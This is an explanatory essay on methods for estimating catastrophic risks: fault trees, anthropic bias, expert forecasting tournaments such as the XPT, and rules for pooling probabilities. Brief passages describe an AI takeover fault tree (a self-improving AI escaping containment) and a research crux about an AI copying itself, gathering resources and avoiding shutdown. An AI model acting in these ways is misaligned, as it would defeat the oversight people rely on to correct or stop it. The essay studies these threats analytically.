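Barrett and colleagues arranged these steps in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to its possible causes. They multiplied the probabilities where several things must all happen, and added the rates where any one of several routes is enough. In a crisis, for example, a single sensor report might be enough if officers couldn't resolve it in time. They assumed that a crisis was most likely to occur once in 50 years and would last 13 to 30 days. They also included nuclear terrorism that a government might mistake for an attack by the other country, but this added little to the total.

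The chance of a launch in the last step was the hardest number to estimate. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alert that had reached that step, in 1995, when Russia mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile and its leaders decided not to fire. With one alert and no launch, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), a 1 in 3 chance of launch next time. For steps with no known failures, the team used the full probability distribution behind the rule instead of its average. But with so few cases, the estimates still depend mostly on the starting assumption.

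They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from its range. The median risk of accidental war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the range widened in relative terms, with a top (5%) 5,000 times its bottom (0.001%).

History is a weak check on these results. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out only an average risk above 8% a year, with 95% confidence. They also used false-alarm counts that were three decades old and assumed that the Russian system worked like the American one. Because they used Laplace's reasoning, including fewer false alarms in the model means fewer opportunities for war but raises the estimated danger of each alarm, since there are fewer past cases in which officers handled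 one safely.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Many of the errors in the inputs affect both figures, so the threefold reduction is probably more reliable than either figure.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) extends the approach to 14 ways a nuclear war could start but does not give an overall probability. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war are based largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

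Estimates can differ widely even when they follow the same steps. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over research that modifies influenza viruses in the laboratory. Both sides multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes and spreads. Their estimates of pandemic risk differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

A fault tree can show what would have to go wrong for a threat that has never occurred. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes one for a takeover by artificial superintelligence. The takeover requires that people build an AI that can improve itself and fail to contain it, that the AI's goals are harmful, and that nothing deters it. Baum and Barrett think the tree is useful mostly for setting out these assumptions, because any probabilities assigned to them will often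 be uncertain.

### What a record of survival can't show

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. If 1,000 planets like Earth each faced a 1% chance of such a disaster, about 990 would still have people on them afterwards, compared with about 100 if the chance were 90%. In either case, the survivors would find no such disaster in their history. Researchers call this gap in the evidence an anthropic shadow.

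Ord calculated a limit on natural risk from 2,000 centuries of human survival. One objection is that anyone able to do the calculation must belong to a species that has survived. Philosophers disagree about how far people can treat their own existence as evidence that the danger was low, so such a limit needs other support.

Estimates for natural hazards have such support, because the same processes cause disasters of many sizes. If asteroids large enough to kill everyone struck every few thousand years, smaller ones would strike much more often and leave far more craters than geologists find. The Moon's craters also record past impacts, and astronomers can count the asteroids still in orbit. Baum and Barrett call asteroid impact perhaps the best understood global catastrophic risk. Even so, the most detailed study they found defined a disaster as an impact releasing at least 200 megatons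 of energy, and nobody knows how many people such an impact would kill.

Near misses also help in estimating risk. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.4% a year. At that rate, there is a 67% chance of no strikes in 100 years, so someone who counted only strikes would probably underestimate the danger. Counting asteroids of the same size that passed close to Earth would give a better estimate.

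Some researchers have tried to allow for the shadow directly. Samotsvety cites a calculation by Bostrom of how often a physics catastrophe might destroy all life on a habitable planet. If this happened often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

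A long natural record is less useful when conditions change. Beard and colleagues report David Manheim's argument that air travel, huge cities and factory farming may have made the worst pandemics more likely than history suggests.

Physicists used the Moon's survival to assess the risk from a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, which limits how dangerous similar collisions can be. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that one group's limits on the risk from ten years of experiments ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on assumptions about how the dangerous particles would form. Kent also stresses that these are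 upper bounds. The actual risk could be lower, so a chart bar drawn at the bound would present the worst case as an estimate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Another weakness of very low probability estimates, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, is that they hold only if the calculation behind them is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to account for the chance that the calculation is wrong.

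Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the total chance of X is the chance of X with a sound argument plus the chance of X with a flawed one. Each part is the probability of that state of the argument times the probability of X in that state. In symbols, where the bar means "given",

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

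The published calculation supplies only P(X|A), one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks solid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

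A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Another study found errors, mostly in rounding or copying, in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Errors can also lie in the underlying theory or in the way a model applies it. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: the chance that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If each part had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being unsound.

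Extra doubt usually raises an estimate as low as one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. The objection that doubt could just as well lower a probability is true for middling estimates. Another objection is that doubt can never disappear, because any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt, because two such arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one alone.

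The weakest part of the method is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is a guess in the example. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 2 in a billion. The formula can't provide this number, but it shows that the published calculation doesn't either.

On a chart, this correction mostly affects the smallest risks. A 10% estimate would hardly change. But Ord's later figure for stellar explosions, one in a billion, would rise to about one in a million if it depended on a single argument and made no allowance for error. That would put it level with his figure for asteroids, which is about 1,000 times higher in his table.

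### How good the published estimates are

The review by Beard and colleagues is mainly about the methods behind published estimates. They judged each method by four criteria:

- **Rigour:** how well it uses the limited evidence.
- **Uncertainty:** how well it measures doubt and avoids bias.
- **Accessibility:** how easily a small research group can use it.
- **Utility:** how much it helps people who set policy or priorities.

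These are their ratings for the methods that use models or abstract argument:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |

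The abstract arguments include the "doomsday argument" about humanity's prospects, which assumes that people alive today are at a typical point in human history. One version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century, while another gives less than a 2.5% chance within 5,100 years. Bayesian networks resemble fault trees but can handle causes that affect one another. At the time of the review, nobody had used them to study existential risk directly.

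In these informal ratings, the methods that handle uncertainty best are also the hardest to use, because they need detailed knowledge and skilled modellers. No method did well on all four criteria.

Beard and colleagues were more critical of how people use the results, finding that researchers still often cite weak estimates when sounder ones exist. One widely cited figure for the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Several authors cite a probability of extinction from an unpublished 2006 working paper that is no longer available online. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review that appeared after Ord's book, still includes the informal 2008 conference survey among its sources for the probability of a pandemic.

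Beard and colleagues blame reputation for much of the bad practice. Researchers who admit uncertainty may look less credible, and those who show their reasoning make it easier for others to find mistakes. A single confident number from a well-known person can also win more acceptance than a careful range from a group. In the review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without pointing to specific data, models or arguments.

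## Estimates from expert judgement

Estimates of the risk from AI depend on opinion mostly because there is little other evidence. No AI has caused a global catastrophe, so forecasters have no past cases to count, and there are too few smaller AI disasters to extrapolate from. Most routes to extinction raise the same difficulty. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, extinction would require events that have been very rare or have never happened. Anyone who wants a probability for such an event has to ask people what they believe, which is called elicitation.

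Asking people for forecasts works best when they soon find out whether they were right. In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on many questions and the organisers score them as the answers come in. Superforecasters built their records this way, mostly on questions that resolved within two years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and short-term events that reveal long-term danger are hard to find. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, found fundamental weaknesses in every forecasting method they reviewed, including expert judgement, statistical forecasting and prediction markets.

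The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT with these problems in mind. Many of the figures now in risk charts come from the XPT.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some summaries swap the last two numbers, which must be wrong because 88 superforecasters answered the question about nuclear catastrophe. Some of the experts specialised in one threat, such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others studied existential risk in general. The results for each threat usually compare superforecasters with "domain experts", meaning experts in that field.

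The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, discussed the questions and updated their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and the discussion continued.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and its members could update once more.

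Each team also kept a shared document with its best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for good written reasons and paid for accuracy on short-run questions. Paying for accuracy doesn't work for forecasts that run to 2100, because forecasters would have to wait too long for the money and nobody would be left to receive it if humanity went extinct.

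For the long-run questions, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Forecasters who expect the others to give their best estimate of the truth do best by giving their own. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* by randomly assigning people to different incentives. Those who predicted other people's forecasts were as accurate as those whose pay depended on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

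That test had to use events whose outcomes the researchers could check, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who is sure that everyone else is wrong gets a better score by predicting the others' answers than by giving their own. The XPT dealt with this by asking participants for their own beliefs separately from their predictions of other people's.

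### What the two groups predicted

These were the main medians for 2100, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and its later summary of the AI results:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
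| Extinction from AI, by the same definition | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts gave about twice the superforecasters' probability for a catastrophe, but six times their probability for extinction. Dividing the medians in the second row by those in the first gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would go on to end humanity, about 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. Participants who thought extinction from AI unlikely pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down.

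The institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, the gap is 2.62 points on AI and 0.48 on nuclear weapons. But the experts' estimate is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons, so the two disagreements would look almost the same size on a logarithmic chart.

Answers were also strongly correlated across threats. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, even though the threats have little in common scientifically. Participants may differ in how fragile they think civilisation is, or in how readily they give large numbers for any disaster. Either way, the estimates in a chart that draws on one panel are not independent, and replacing a few optimists with pessimists would probably raise all of them.

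### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement, or at least show which arguments were persuasive. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though participants could be paid for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

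Participants have offered more ordinary explanations. In replies to the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics and then waiting more than a week for feedback. Others blamed the slow comment threads, the anonymous usernames and teams of about a dozen people who never got to know one another. Some complained of careless answers, including some that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent. One superforecaster thought most of the useful discussion was over within a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Many of this person's fellow superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was another round of hype.

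Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every catastrophe and extinction risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The lower figure is not necessarily better, even though people who understand others' views may have thought more carefully. Most participants gave low estimates, and people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view would predict the group well without knowing anything more about AI.

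The choice of participants matters at least as much as what they discussed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists look for the most useful ways to do good, and many of them see AI as one of the greatest dangers of the century. Recruiting from the movement may therefore have raised the experts' median estimate of the risk from AI. Voluntary surveys have a similar weakness. Only 17% of the AI researchers invited to a 2022 survey replied, and those who were worried about AI may have been more willing to respond.

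The experts also dropped out at a much higher rate, about 51% compared with 19% for the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that a long tournament about the end of the world attracts experts who are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, though nobody tested participants' personalities. The organisers warn that the volunteers can't be taken to represent all the experts in their fields, but a chart bar labelled "experts" leaves out that warning.

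### Percentages or odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1-in-X". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities. One was a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), another was being killed by lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000), and another was a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians were now very different:

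| Outcome by 2100 | Asked in percentages | Asked in odds, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Rewording the question lowered the public's estimate by just under six orders of magnitude. AI and asteroids, the highest and nearly the lowest risks in Ord's table, differ by only five.

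The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages and also gave ten examples, so it is unclear which change mattered more. People usually see percentages in settings such as elections, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, so 1% may feel like the smallest sensible answer. They see odds used for much smaller chances, such as winning a lottery. The examples may also have acted as anchors, pulling guesses towards them; the median estimate for extinction was slightly below the example of a newborn becoming president. A survey that used percentages with the same ten examples, or odds with none, would help separate the two explanations.

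The lower answer isn't necessarily better. A chance of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is one-fifteenth of Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone, though his figure also covers disasters short of extinction. Most of those surveyed probably had no definite probability in mind and produced one to fit the question. Other polls of the public suggest this too. In earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although their most common answer was about 1%.

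It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to experts and superforecasters. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be weaker for both. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. The answers give this some support, since superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001% were willing to go far below 1%.

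But a weaker effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of ten and left the superforecasters' answers unchanged, the gap between the groups on AI would disappear. The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored answers, since it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The employee said in 2023 that a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way. Two years later, the institute still listed methods for improving such forecasts as future work.

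### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. These 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across the whole tournament, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

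On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
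| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' AI forecasts were closer than the superforecasters', but this is limited evidence that they understand AI better or that their higher risk estimates deserve more trust. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. The same advances in language models also lay behind all four AI results, so these results count for less than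 four independent successes would.

Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule.

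The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero. One reader of the original results had noted that a few forecasters with excellent recent records, including Samotsvety, were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that this was a very small sample.

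Even a perfect record on short-run questions would leave most of the disagreement in place. Suppose that someone thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right probability of extinction from AI. If humanity reaches 2100 without such an extinction, the chance that the experts' figure was right becomes

0.97 / (0.97 + 0.9962) = 49.3%.

Nearly eight decades of survival would hardly show whether the superforecasters or the experts had the better estimate, because both groups thought survival was much the more likely outcome. A better test has to use events that would happen sooner if one group were right, and the next batch of XPT questions may provide some in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) exists. The superforecasters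 gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller follow-up study on AI risk alone. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were AI experts. The worried participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The two groups illustrate a strong disagreement, but neither is a representative sample of any profession.

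Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and argued by text and video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worrier 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this study, that meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

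The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' from 25% to 20%. Six worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the disagreement doesn't seem to be due to the lack of time or understanding that some readers of the XPT had suspected.

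Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Consistent beliefs limit how much any crux can be expected to do. The average of a person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the present estimate. The study gives the example of a worrier at 25% who thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the worrier's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%:

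0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

This person would be greatly reassured by the event, but doesn't expect it.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The worriers would be somewhat relieved if years of further progress produced no such ability. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many other popular topics, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were weaker cruxes.

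The groups were much closer about the distant future. They were asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human wellbeing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the worriers 40%. Their final estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 had differed by a factor of about 170. The new question changed both the deadline and the outcome, so the answers don't show how much each change narrowed the gap, but timing was clearly important. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worrier 88%, that by 2100 people would build AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

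These dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. The worriers noted that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and feared that AI could do the same to people. They also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did. Both starting points are hard to test by 2030.

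The label "sceptic" can also mislead. Several people in that group said they found their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence, but it means that 11 similar estimates from one circle of colleagues contain less information than 11 independent ones.

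### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have larger panels and ask about AI under stated conditions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The answers, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

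| By 2100, median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a catastrophe from AI | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk of such a catastrophe | About 30% | 67% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

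Neither column is a forecast of what will happen, because a forecast would also need the probability of each scenario, including those in between. Estimates in a 2022 survey also depended on the assumed scenario. XPT superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 when told to assume that artificial general intelligence or comparably transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

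Forecasts of expert opinion can be mistaken for probabilities of events, as happened with an early LEAP result. The panel had to predict what percentage of its members would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a panelist who was certain what would happen with AI could still answer 60% for a scenario if they expected 60% of the panel to choose it. After a reader objected, the institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

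Superforecasters were more worried than the other groups about smaller AI disasters. Respondents to the 2026 survey also estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had been the least worried about extinction, and the public had been in the middle. Superforecasters evidently think AI is likely to cause serious harm but doubt that it could kill nearly everyone.

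Another survey produced more alarming headlines, but its threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the XPT's. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, civilisation-scale harm that is hard to measure in deaths or money, or $100 billion in losses, which a wave of fraud could cause without killing anyone.

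If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The categories overlap, as Samotsvety's do, so the implied chance is lower. When the experts considered a scenario in which people took practical steps to reduce the risks, only five of the 24 stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

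Asking experts how their forecast would change under certain conditions can also reveal that it is already out of date. In a 2025 panel on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, most of whom had doctorates, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability. The institute found that the experts had underestimated what existing models could do. A bar drawn at 0.3% would therefore reflect both the experts' view of the danger and their mistaken view of the technology.

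## Pooling many estimates into one number

An expert panel produces dozens of different estimates for each threat, but a bar in a chart can show only one. The rule chosen for pooling them can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose five people estimate the chance that some threat will cause human extinction by 2100. They answer 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 50%. Four common rules turn these answers into four different numbers:

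| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle answer | 0.4% |
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 11% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the answers and take the fifth root | 0.16% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert the answers to odds, take the geometric mean of those, and convert back | 0.18% |

The mean is 70 times the geometric mean, although both use the same five answers.

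A geometric mean is an ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. The base-ten logarithms of the five answers are about −6, −4, −2.4, −1.3 and −0.3. They average −2.8, so the geometric mean is 10^−2.8, or about 0.16%.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 5% gives 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. For small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost the same, which is why the last two rows of the table nearly agree. As the probability approaches 100%, the odds become much larger than the probability. If the most worried person had answered 99% instead of 50%, the geometric mean would still be only 0.18%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise to 0.46%.

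Odds are used because the plain geometric mean doesn't treat an event and its opposite consistently. The five people's implied chances of survival range from 99.9999% down to 50%, with a geometric mean of 86.1%. The geometric means for extinction and survival then add up to only 86.3%. Scaling both up to total 100% raises the chance of extinction to 0.18%, the same as the geometric mean of odds gives.

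### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right rule if one of the five people has the correct probability and nobody knows which one. Each answer then has a 1 in 5 chance of being correct, and weighting the answers by those chances gives their mean. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this as one of its main arguments for preferring the mean to the geometric mean of odds.

In the example, the 50% answer contributes 10 of the mean's 11 percentage points. The lowest answers barely affect the mean, which would still be 11% if the 0.0001% answer were 10,000 times smaller. The same change would cut the geometric mean from 0.16% to 0.025%.

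That sensitivity is good when the low answer comes from someone with strong evidence that a disaster is nearly impossible. But as *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out, one unreliable person can also move an average of log odds (the logarithms of the odds) as far as they like. The median barely moves in either case.

One reader of the essay gave the example of a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning with random numbers at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader replied with a case in which the same ten answers should lead to the opposite conclusion. Ten people are asked whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine estimate the odds from the length of the sequence, while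 the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus. A chart-maker who has only the ten answers can't tell which case applies.

Another test is whether pooled numbers add up. In an example from the essay, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%. So if a chart shows the median estimate for each cause of extinction, its bars may not add up to the pooled total, even if every participant's own answers did.

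All four rules give the wrong answer when people hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, look at independent evidence, and both move to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so their combined evidence favours it by nine to one, and the pooled answer should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and moved up to 25%, the pooled answer should be 50%. Every rule in the table would give 25% in both cases. To do better, survey researchers have to find out what people believed before they saw the evidence, and how much of their evidence they share.

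The geometric mean of odds has a good record on questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared several rules for pooling about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. It also did slightly better than both on about 850 settled Metaculus questions, with an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better.

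These results are of little help in choosing how to pool forecasts of extinction. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% gets 0.00000001, so a hundredfold disagreement hardly affects the average score. Forecasters would also need many comparable questions about very unlikely events to find out which pooling rule works best.

### Answers of exactly zero

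A single answer of zero makes both geometric means zero, whatever the other answers are. Similarly, a single answer of 100% makes the geometric mean of odds infinite. The arithmetic mean and the median can include either answer.

Analysts often avoid this problem by dropping the zeros, but that can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the most optimistic of the five people had said 0 instead of 0.0001%, dropping that answer would have raised the geometric mean sixfold, to 1%.

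In the XPT, 7 of the 163 people who gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 answered exactly zero, as did 10 of the 161 who answered for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI and eight of the ten for nuclear weapons. The people who answered zero probably meant that the chance was too small to put a number on, since nobody can be certain that humanity will survive. But a chart-maker still has to decide how to handle the zeros. Treating each AI zero as 1 in a quadrillion, instead of dropping it, would reduce the geometric mean by a factor of about 3.5.

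### How far apart the XPT answers were

The table below converts each participant's answer for 2100 into a constant yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. It combines superforecasters and experts and leaves out answers of zero.

| Yearly chance of extinction from | 5th percentile | Geometric mean | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 170 |
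| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 107,000 | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 1 in 515 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 7,800 |

The 95th percentile estimate is about 489,000 times the 5th for AI and about 5,760 times the 5th for nuclear weapons. For both risks, the choice of pooling rule changes the result about 22-fold, so estimates vary far more between people than between rules. Still, that 22-fold difference is larger than the eightfold gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians for AI. The rule matters even more for natural causes, because a few high answers raise the mean to 179 times the geometric mean.

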